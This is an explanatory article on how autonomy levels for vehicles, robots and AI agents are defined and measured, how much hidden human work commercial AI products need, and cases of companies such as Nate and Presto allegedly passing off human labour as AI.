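# How autonomous commercial AI systems are, how much human work they need, and why developers rarely say

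## Autonomy levels and the people behind an AI product

Commercial AI systems now include driverless taxis, delivery robots, services that read invoices or answer customers' questions, and AI agents, which are programs that use tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal. Companies commonly sell them as autonomous. A product may be correctly described that way and still depend on people while it runs. A driver may watch the road, an employee in an operations centre may respond when a vehicle gets stuck, or a contractor may finish what the software could not. Human involvement includes all such work, whether people perform, approve, assist with, monitor or correct a task. Since the 1970s, engineers have used numbered autonomy levels to describe how work is divided between people and machines. Each level specifies which decisions the system makes and which a person makes.

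In 2021 Tesla was selling cars with a driving feature called Autopilot. The name did not make clear who steers, who watches for pedestrians and who takes over when the feature fails. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an interview about the car industry's standard vocabulary, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for that vocabulary, explained that Autopilot was a driver support feature. It could steer and hold a speed, but the driver had to pay attention the whole time. Drivers using General Motors' Super Cruise also had to pay attention, even though they could take their hands off the wheel. The person supervising these features is visible in the driver's seat, but the people behind many other AI products work in another building or another country, and the customer never meets them.

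### Five groups of people

Suppose a company sells a service that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. A bookkeeper at the customer's office checks each proposed payment and releases it with a click, so she is a user who supervises. The company also has staff who assist live. When the software cannot tell whether a smudged figure is a 3 or an 8, an employee on shift answers, and the software continues with the payment. The software cannot process handwritten invoices at all, so typists enter them from start to finish. The typists are workers who do the task itself, and if the customer believes that software read those invoices, their work is concealed human labour. The next morning, reviewers check a sample of completed payments and correct any errors. Much earlier, labellers marked the total, the date and the supplier's name on a hundred thousand old invoices so that the model could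 learn to find them.

The less the software has left to do after a person helps, the closer live assistance comes to doing the task. When the employee on shift gives one answer, the software still has to make the payment, whereas the typist leaves it almost nothing to do.

The bookkeeper, the employee on shift, the typists and the reviewers all count as human involvement in operation, but the labellers do not. A rough test is whether someone would have more work if the customer sent twice as many invoices tomorrow. The bookkeeper would have more to approve, the employee more figures to settle and the typists more to type. The reviewers would also have more to check, unless the company sampled a smaller share of the invoices. The labellers would have nothing more to do, because they finished before the service went on sale.

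Labelling often takes a great deal of work, but a measure of autonomy that included it would class nearly every commercial AI product as human-run, because people wrote or marked the material from which nearly every model learned. The measure could not separate a service that reads 99 invoices in 100 without help from one that reads none. A company also pays for a set of labels once and spreads the expense over all later invoices, while it pays for typing again with every invoice. An investor who mistakes typing for labelling will therefore misjudge whether the business gets cheaper to run as it grows. The service also depends on typists from day to day, and handwritten invoices go unpaid when they are absent.

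Work that keeps a system running can also help develop it, since a company can use typists' invoice entries to train later models. This work still counts as involvement, whatever the typists' job title, because the system needed the entries to process the current invoices. A reviewer who corrects a wrong payment has made an intervention, meaning a single occasion on which a person acts so that a system can continue, finish or avoid an error. A reviewer who only counts errors for a monthly chart has not intervened, but is still involved because they are monitoring a running system.

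### From undersea robots to cars

The best-known early scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how human operators could control remote underwater vehicles and mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. In the wording that later writers usually quote, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always reports to the operator. At level 8 it acts and then reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if the program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the operator.

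The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because a level 5 machine does nothing if the operator has left the room, while a level 6 machine acts anyway. A seller could describe either machine as having a human in the loop.

A single ladder treats automation as one quantity. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised it by separating four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The invoice service reads most documents and compares them with orders automatically, but it only recommends a payment, and makes the transfer only after the bookkeeper clicks. One number for the whole service would hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it, and can require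 new coordination from the operator. Moving up the scale therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the hours of human work.

The car industry has its own scale, J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels. They depend on who or what steers and controls speed, watches the road and responds to what happens there, and provides the fallback. Fallback means continuing to drive or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for.

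| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited conditions |
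| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Autopilot and Super Cruise are Level 2 systems. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in whether a person or the system provides the fallback when normal automated driving can't continue. When a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who then drives around it. When a Level 4 car in a city centre has a serious fault, the system switches on the hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. Some Level 3 systems can also park themselves if the road has a free shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because the person would have to take over if the same fault occurred on a bridge without one.

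That person does not have to be in the car. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The vehicle signals the operations centre. If an employee there uses a joystick and the vehicle's cameras to steer it past, that is remote driving, and Wendling put such a vehicle at Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the vehicle steers itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is at Level 4.

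SAE International's written definitions include the example of a Level 4 campus delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself, and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. So a company can use remote driving at Level 4, provided the vehicle does not depend on it to reach safety.

### Scales for AI agents and for research tasks

Driving is one well-defined task, but an AI agent may receive almost any task, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) based their scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on the user's role. They imagined an agent helping a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model, its tools and the computer it shares with the user stay the same, and only the user's role varies.

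At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research, opens the browser and finds the data, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work (the user might keep the data analysis), and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and answers questions about which literature to explore but may be unable to take over directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only for help with obstacles such as a missing password, or for consent to an action with real consequences. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

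The difference between the user as consultant (Level 3) and as approver (Level 4) is smaller than the names suggest. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a Level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and waits for the user to approve it.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels in sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required products to reach at least Level 2 to be among the 30 documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. But other scales use the same words with different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the consultant is a level 2 AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user at Level 3, where the agent is in charge.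 Customers therefore learn little from an advertisement for "Level 3 autonomy" unless the company names the scale.

For anyone interested in hidden human work, a more serious problem is that a scale built around the user can miss it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent, so an "approver" may be software. The scale also leaves out the vendor's own staff. A customer who sends a request and gets back a finished report has the experience of a Level 5 observer, whether an agent or a team of contractors wrote it.

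The remaining scale grades tasks instead of products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted to know how much of AI research AI can do. O\*NET, the usual database of occupational tasks in the United States, was too coarse for this. One of its entries for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, lists more than sixty finer tasks, such as watching a training run and catching faults as they emerge, and rates each from 0 to 5. The prefix AL, for automation level, distinguishes these ratings from SAE's.

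At AL0 AI adds nothing, and at AL1 it is occasionally convenient for looking things up or polishing text. At AL2 it speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At AL3 it does large pieces of the task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At AL5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The researchers estimated the ratings themselves, call them "quite subjective", and invite others to find better methods. Grading by task avoids one fault of grading by product, because a laboratory whose agents write nearly all its code but choose none of its experiments would get a different rating for each task.

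### What a level leaves out

A driverless taxi that stops for advice from its operations centre every 5 miles on average and one that does so every 5,000 miles can both be SAE Level 4. Each waits safely until a person tells it that the object ahead is an empty bag, or draws it a path around some roadworks, and then drives on by itself. This is called remote assistance, and SAE International sets no limit on how often a Level 4 vehicle may receive it.

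If each taxi were part of a fleet of 100 like it, with every car covering 200 miles a day, staff would answer 4,000 calls a day for the first fleet and four for the second. At two minutes a call, that is about 133 hours of work a day for the first fleet and eight minutes for the second. The first company would need about seventeen people on eight-hour shifts just to answer calls, while the second could leave them to employees with other jobs. Both companies could truthfully tell customers and investors that they run Level 4 taxis.

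The scale can even rank vehicles in the opposite order from the human work they need. A car that never asks for advice but relies on a remote driver for the fallback once every 50,000 miles is Level 3 under J3016, because Level 4 rules out any kind of situation in which a person must provide the fallback. SAE International would not consider this a defect, since its levels don't imply that 4 is better than 3. It rejects in-between grades such as 2.5 because they would make it less clear who is responsible for what. A legislator deciding whether the person in the driver's seat may fall asleep needs to know how the roles are divided, and how often the car calls for help is irrelevant to that decision. But the level is misleading when a seller offers it as a measure of how little human work a product needs.

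The manufacturer assigns the level based on the design, not on measurement, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. The scale also defines people's roles by what the design expects of them, so a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as its fallback-ready user.

One product can also span several levels. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner may switch all of them off and drive at Level 0. SAE International therefore assigns levels to features and advises against the phrase "autonomous vehicle". If the owner uses only the Level 4 valet parking, the car drives itself for just the last few hundred metres of each trip. A software agent's level also depends on its settings, which a user can change in the middle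 of a task.

### Capability, permission and practice

An AI system's autonomy can mean what it could do alone (capability), what its developer or user allows it to do alone (permission), or what it does alone once people are using it (practice). Companies and their critics often argue about different things because one side is talking about capability and the other about practice.

Feng and colleagues' central argument is that an agent's autonomy is a decision its developers make, separate from its capability. A very capable agent operates at a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day. A high level therefore doesn't prove that an agent is skilled, since the developer may only have removed the checks.

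An AI product may run with less human supervision than its developer requires, or with more than its autonomy level implies. In 2021, Tesla's Autopilot could keep a car in its lane, but Tesla permitted its use only with an attentive driver, whom the car monitored through a sensor that detected hands on the steering wheel. Some owners hung a counterweight on the wheel to fool the sensor, and some left the driver's seat. Tesla then announced that it would use a camera inside the car to check on drivers. In test fleets, by contrast, a car designed for Level 4 keeps that classification on the road even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes, so a person may be watching every mile of a "Level 4" drive.

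None of the scales directly records how systems are used in practice. J3016's levels reflect what the manufacturer intends, and Feng and colleagues' levels reflect the role that the developer has designed for the user. Epoch AI's researchers come closer, since they estimate how far current AI automates each task, but such an estimate can mix what models can do with what laboratories let them do. Surveys of products have the same limitation. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. Where a platform lets customers build their own agents, they described the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. That is a sensible way to catalogue risk, but it does not show how customers ordinarily run their agents.

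Records of use would help, but the number of approvals in a log may not show how closely a user supervised the agent. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent must get approval for 200 actions in a day, and its user reads the first ten requests and clicks through the rest. The log will contain 200 human approvals, though the user considered only ten of the actions. If the same user turns on auto-approve the next day but follows every step on the screen, ready to stop the agent, that day's log will contain no approvals despite the closer supervision.

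## How to measure the human work a system needs

The most familiar measure is the intervention rate, the number of interventions per unit of work. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2006 attempt to agree on measures for mobile robots, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues proposed counting an operator's unplanned interventions per unit of time. Suppose a delivery robot is designed to wait at every main road until an operator clears it to cross. Because this help is planned, the robot could cross fifty roads with fifty clearances and no counted interventions. It is safer to count every time the system needed a person to continue, whether or not the help was planned.

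Measuring help per kilometre or per delivery avoids a problem with hourly rates, which fall when a robot slows down. A robot that needs help once per kilometre needs it six times an hour at 6 km/h but only three times an hour at 3 km/h. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same problem with neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its progress becomes unacceptably slow. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time.

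An intervention rate measures how often people help a system, but not how long the help lasts. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute mission in which one person supervised a team of robots exploring an underground course. The paper calls the robots "highly autonomous", and the supervisor took manual control only five times. But these interventions lasted 217 seconds on average, for a total of about 18 minutes, or 30% of the mission.

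A company can instead report the share of tasks that its system completes without help. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zetta-RSR*, had a robot attempt ten everyday tasks in a row, such as closing a laptop and wiping a blackboard, and gave no credit for any task a person helped with. Their best version averaged 91%. This is a strict test of the robot but a poor measure of human labour, because a task scores zero whether the person nudged a pen for two seconds or did the whole job.

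### Minutes, robots per operator and standby

Human minutes per task, meaning total human working time divided by the number of tasks, come closer to what a company pays for. Steinfeld and colleagues suggested a related ratio of operator time to robot time. If an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), a study of robot fleets that learn under human supervision, divides successful tasks by human time. Only successes count, so failures that take no human time don't raise a robot's score.

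Human time is hard to record. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that most of the effort of running a robot is mental, and that an observer can't tell whether an operator is concentrating or daydreaming. One of their suggestions was to give the operator a second task, such as counting birds along the robot's route, and to treat any improvement in the bird count as a sign that the robot needed less attention.

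A log of who controlled the robot will leave out much of the human work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) analysed search missions in which remote control took up 3.6% of the time. While the robots explored by themselves, the operator reviewed their list of detected objects and removed false alarms. Zheng and colleagues trained their robot on 300 human demonstrations that ran for about 12 hours in total but took 32 hours of human work to produce. That work was for training rather than operation, but a service that logs only operators' time at the controls could understate its labour in the same way.

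Companies with fleets often prefer to say how many robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich called this number fan-out and calculated it from two durations. If an operator can leave a robot alone for nine minutes and must then spend one minute on it, the fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10. If the robot moves at half the speed, so that it takes 18 minutes to reach its next problem, the fan-out rises to 19, although the 19 slower robots together cover no more ground than the 10 faster ones did.

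The calculation also assumes that robots need help one at a time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed the help one robot needed in each of four tasks and estimated the load on an operator serving ten such robots. In the most demanding task, involving a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running, so ten robots would occupy the operator 31% of the time. The paper notes that this average puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the ten robots got into trouble independently, two or more would need the operator at the same moment about 4% of the time. But one rainstorm can stop all the delivery robots on the same streets, so their problems aren't independent.

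A company can therefore raise the number of robots per operator by letting robots wait longer, or by giving some of the work to people with other job titles. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from the fleet manager and from the field operator, who goes to the vehicle when remote help fails. A ratio of vehicles to remote operators leaves out fleet managers and field operators.

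Another kind of human work is standby, the time staff spend on duty waiting for calls. If a stuck robot blocks a pavement, someone has to answer quickly, so the company needs a person on shift even if only three calls come in all day. Standby per delivery falls as a fleet grows, because one person can cover more robots. A pilot with four robots will therefore look labour-intensive on this measure even if the robots work very well.

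### The autonomy coefficient

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, wanted one number that would expose companies selling human labour as AI. They define it as

α = decisions made by AI alone ÷ all decisions

so that α is 0 if people have a hand in every decision and 1 if they have a hand in none. They pair it with a formula for the total cost of running the system. In simplified letters, it is

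C = N × [α × (a + γ × r) + (1 − α) × (a + h)]

N is the number of tasks, and a is the cost of having the AI process one. The AI's decision stands for a share α of the tasks, and people later review a fraction γ of those decisions at a cost of r each. A person decides each of the remaining tasks, a share of 1 − α, at a cost of h. The company still pays a for each of these tasks because the AI tried them first.

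A hypothetical invoice service with an α of 0.90 processes 1,000 invoices. Running the AI on all of them at 1 cent each costs $10. The AI handles 900 without a typist, and reviewers check one in ten of those at 20 cents each, which costs $18. A typist enters the other 100 at $1 each, which costs $100. The total is $128, and human work accounts for 92% of it, even though the service is 90% autonomous.

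The definition doesn't specify what counts as one decision. Suppose each invoice has ten fields, and a typist corrects a single field on 300 of the 1,000 invoices. Then α is 0.70 if each invoice is one decision and 0.97 if each field is. A seller who can choose the unit after seeing the data has an incentive to count fields, because that gives the higher α.

Mairittha and colleagues also treat a decision as the AI's own if people check it only afterwards or periodically. If staff review every payment the next morning, α can still be 1, and their work appears only in the γ × r part of the cost formula. α also doesn't depend on whether the decisions are right, so software that never asks for help has an α of 1 even if it misreads a third of all invoices.

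The evidence for the coefficient comes from one case, an unnamed system marketed as AI and the system that replaced it. Mairittha and colleagues calculated that the old system had an α of 0.38 and that human time made up more than 90% of its decision-making cost. They classed it as "Human-Instead-of-AI", their term for any supposed AI product with an α below 0.5. They don't derive that threshold, and they acknowledge that it may not suit fields such as medicine and aviation. The cost figure adds little, because human time costs far more than computing. The imaginary invoice service also passes 90%, even though its α is far above 0.5.

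The replacement had to reach an α of 0.8 before launch. Early versions failed at 0.45, and after three rounds of re-engineering it reached 0.85. That score comes from a trial in which the AI and a person decided the same tasks separately, and every disagreement counted as a task that needed a human. It measures how often the two agreed, and doesn't show how often staff stepped in once the new system was running. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.38, which describes a system in operation.

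### Two services and three rankings

Imagine two services that each handle 1,000 orders a day. In Service A, people spend 10 seconds on each of 700 orders, perhaps to confirm an address. In Service B, people handle only 50 complicated orders but spend 10 minutes on each.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that people touch | 700 | 50 |
| α | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Time per touched order | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
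| Human working time per day | 1.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Average human time per order | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |

Service B needs more than four times as much human work as Service A, yet it is far more autonomous as measured by α. Under the 0.5 threshold, A would count as human labour sold as AI, while B would pass easily.

Counting standby time can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A's customers order at all hours and wait at their screens for confirmation, so A must keep someone on duty 24 hours a day. B's customers can wait until the next day for an answer, so one employee can clear all 50 cases in one long shift. A now pays for 24 hours of staff time and B for a little over eight.

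All three rankings are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A customer who doesn't want strangers reading her orders should prefer B, where people see 50 orders instead of 700. If the staff went on strike, A would be unable to complete 70% of its orders, and B 5%. An investor wants to know the paid hours and how they will change as orders increase. A's one person on duty could handle several times as many orders, whereas B would need a second employee almost at once.

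### Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, published unusually detailed figures on its delivery robots in December 2026. The robots cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). They deliver from a Baemin grocery store in the Gangnam district 14 hours a day and drive themselves more than 7,000 kilometres a month. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

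The headline presents a share of distance as a share of journeys, and the difference is large. On a 2-kilometre journey, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres, roughly the width of a road. If an operator helped each robot across one road per journey, the fleet would still cover 99.2% of its distance alone, but no robot would complete a journey without help.

The remaining 0.8% of 7,000 kilometres a month is about 56 kilometres. That could mean about two interventions a day if each covered a kilometre, or nearly 190 a day if each covered ten metres. The percentage may also leave out help given to a robot that is standing still. An operator who studies the camera picture for two minutes and then tells the robot to carry on adds two minutes of work but no distance. The fall in interventions per delivery doesn't show the current rate either, because Woowa gave no starting level. The rate could have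 fallen from four per delivery to one every two deliveries, or from four per ten deliveries to one per twenty.

The number of robots per operator has clearly risen. The Asia Business Daily's *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks* describes an earlier service at a lake park, where Baemin assigned two people to every robot, one in a control room and one on site. Woowa credits its recent gains to no longer having operators watch every robot continuously. The monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Some of the rise from two or three robots per operator to more than 20 may therefore come from people watching less rather than from robots needing less help. The fall in interventions per delivery suggests that both happened.

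Most of the 20 robots are also probably parked at any given moment, so one operator for 20 robots is a much lighter job than it sounds. The robots drove at 1.5 metres per second at launch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"B Mart Orders Delivered by Robots"... Baemin Launches Unmanned Robot Delivery Service*. At that speed, 7,000 kilometres takes about 1,300 hours of driving. The service runs for about 420 hours a month, so on average only three robots would be moving at once, or about six if stops at crossings halve their speed. The newest model can reach 15 km/h, according to Ko's *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026), and the faster the robots go, the fewer are out at once. The early ratio needs the same correction, because the first four robots drove themselves only 56 kilometres in a month and must have stood idle nearly all day.

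The ratio also describes how many robots one operator can oversee. Lim (2026) likewise wrote in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* that one person "can" oversee more than 20 robots, about the size of the whole fleet. If Woowa keeps exactly one operator on duty, it pays for about 420 hours a month, while driving the assisted 56 kilometres at the launch speed would take about ten. The operator would spend the rest on standby, monitoring robots or helping ones that aren't moving. Neither published figure covers the people who collect broken robots from the street or those who load and charge robots at the store. The distance figure also covers travel only as far as the outside of the customer's building, since Woowa is still exploring how to send robots up in lifts to individual doors.

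### The smallest useful set of figures

Four figures would let a reader compare two products if both sellers reported them for the same period and the same unit of work. The unit could be a delivery, an invoice, a robotaxi trip or a software agent's session.

| Figure | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Units attempted, and units completed correctly | Mistaking a system that fails without asking for help for one that needs none |
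| Share of units in which a person acted before the result reached the customer | Missing how much of the service would stop without its staff, and how often people see customers' data |
| Minutes of human work per completed unit, including later checks | Taking Service B for a product that needs almost no human work |
| Paid staff hours per completed unit, including standby | Taking Service A for the cheaper service to staff, though someone must be on duty all night |

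The minutes and hours must cover everyone involved in operation, including contractors, field staff and reviewers. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by moving the work to another employer. Given these four figures, the number of robots per operator only reflects how the company organises its shifts. If each unit is one decision and people act on a unit only to decide it, α is 1 minus the share in the second row.

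Neither Lee nor Lim reports any of the four figures for Baemin. Woowa must already count interventions and deliveries, because it knows that the rate of interventions per delivery fell to an eighth of its earlier level. It could get the paid hours from its shift rosters.

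## When people do the work that is sold as AI

Customers usually can't tell whether software or a person produced a correct result, and some companies have taken advantage of this by telling customers or investors that a machine does work that people do. The practice is older than computers. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine from 1770, toured for 84 years with a human player hidden inside.

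Amazon later gave the same name to a website where companies pay people for small online tasks. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, studied workers on that site and others like it for their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They use the phrase for human work, unseen by users, that keeps apps and AI systems running. Ghost work is broader than concealed human labour, because it includes labelling done before a product goes on sale and work that is invisible even though nobody has lied about it.

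Whether the invoice service from the first section conceals human work depends on what its seller tells customers. If the contract states that typists enter handwritten invoices, the typists are a disclosed human fallback. But the seller misleads customers if it describes typing as the exception when the software also fails on most printed invoices. Reviewers who look at a sample of payments the morning after the software makes them are doing after-the-fact checking. The seller can then truthfully say that software makes the payments, but not that people never see them. If every payment has to wait for a reviewer, however, the reviewer is part of making it.

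A start-up may also run an early version by hand to find out whether anyone wants the service before paying to build the software. Designers call this a Wizard of Oz prototype. It is an ordinary research method when the testers are volunteers who learn the truth afterwards and the people funding the work know that the software doesn't exist yet. The company is concealing the human work if it takes money from people who think the software already exists.

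### Nate's one-tap shopping app

Nate was a New York start-up whose app promised to buy anything from any online shop with a single tap. When a customer pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him at the same time. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the government's claims.

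According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger gave one early investor a presentation describing Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention", and told another that an average order took 10 seconds. The SEC alleges that contractors, most of them in the Philippines, made each purchase by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), says there were hundreds of them. Workers at a second centre, in Romania, joined them later, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of the case.

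Before one fund invested $4 million in Nate, an employee of the fund asked for the company's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. He said the figure excluded problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, and depended on a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee who worked on automation told Saniger that the success rate was "essentially zero".

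The investor had asked about human involvement, but the answer was about "success", which could include orders completed by contractors. The SEC's summary of the case, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), alleges that Nate completed a smaller share of transactions than Saniger told investors, so the figure would be too high even if it included those orders.

Trying the product didn't reveal the human work. An employee of the same fund bought something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders staff were to complete promptly. Delay was one of the few clues an outsider had, because a person needs much longer than 10 seconds to complete a checkout page. Priority treatment would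 have made the delay harder to notice.

Most of Nate's employees didn't know either. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret.

In the autumn of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Nate's engineers wrote bots, simple programs that can complete purchases only on websites someone has prepared them for. The bots soon handled a significant portion of orders, so people must have placed a smaller share. The government considers the company's claims false even after that point, because Saniger had told investors that Nate was not a bot. In his presentation, he had said that bots crash whenever a shop changes its page. The case involves two alleged lies, one about whether people did the work and one about what kind of software did the rest. Both are examples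 of AI washing, which means overstating to customers or investors what a product's AI does.

In June 2022 the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that Saniger continued to insist that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and purchases in certain "edge cases". This sounded plausible because honest companies use people for all of these tasks. Disproving it would have required knowing how many orders people placed.

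Nate could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. It had raised more than $42 million, and its investors lost nearly all of it. Saniger had sold $3 million of his shares to one of these investors in June 2021, the same month he learned that the automation rate was essentially zero.

In June 2026 Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The SEC's civil case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over a company's statements about AI to head for trial instead of settling, so it may be the first in which a defendant contests such evidence in court.

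### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a product that takes spoken orders at drive-throughs. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq in September 2022. In five registration statements over the next seven months, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the version built on Presto's own technology worked. Speech recognition turned the driver's words into text for a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order into the restaurant's system. Software then turned the confirmation into speech for the driver. The software could not process any order without a worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

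Presto also published a "non-intervention" rate of more than 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker in the Philippines typed in a whole order and nobody at the restaurant stepped in, Presto recorded an order without intervention. A product could score above 95% even if people entered all of its orders. Even by this narrow definition, the claim was too broad. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that the average was 85% across restaurants using its own technology, and that only certain locations reached 95%.

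Some of the high completion rates Presto reported, 95% to 99%, were for voice software made by a supplier, Hi Auto, which Presto had installed at its largest customer. Presto had not verified these rates. It also called the software "our technology," which the SEC treated as a separate misleading statement.

Executives at Presto knew about the problem. In October 2022 one of them warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns internally. Presto corrected its statements in a series of filings between October and December 2023, only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

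According to the SEC, Presto misled investors. It raised about $9.5 million from some of those investors in May 2023, three weeks after the last of the five registration statements. An analyst who followed the company thought the "non-intervention" rate covered intervention by anyone, and would have considered the truth important in rating the shares. The SEC made no finding about whether the restaurants were misled, although Presto's executives had worried about confusing them too.

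Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again. Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that the settlement involved no payment. The SEC had considered the company's poor finances, its cooperation and its later disclosures. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares in August 2024. Verdict Foodservice's *Presto Automation completes sale of assets to Remus Capital-led consortium* (2025) reported that Presto's assets also changed hands in January 2025, going to a group of investors led by Remus Capital, which planned to expand the voice business under the name Presto Phoenix.

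No court tested the SEC's findings, but the central facts are better established than those about Nate because Presto itself disclosed in its filings that people handled every order at most locations and 70% of orders at the few test sites.

### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Shoppers in a store with Amazon's Just Walk Out system take what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and sensors track which items each shopper picks up, and software produces the receipt. In *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled* (2023), Theo Wayt of The Information found that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions.

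Hardly anyone noticed the story at the time. It spread in April 2024, when Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its Fresh supermarkets. In the popular version, people in India watched shoppers on camera and rang up their purchases. Wayt objected to that version in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) and used it as an example of how online media distort information.

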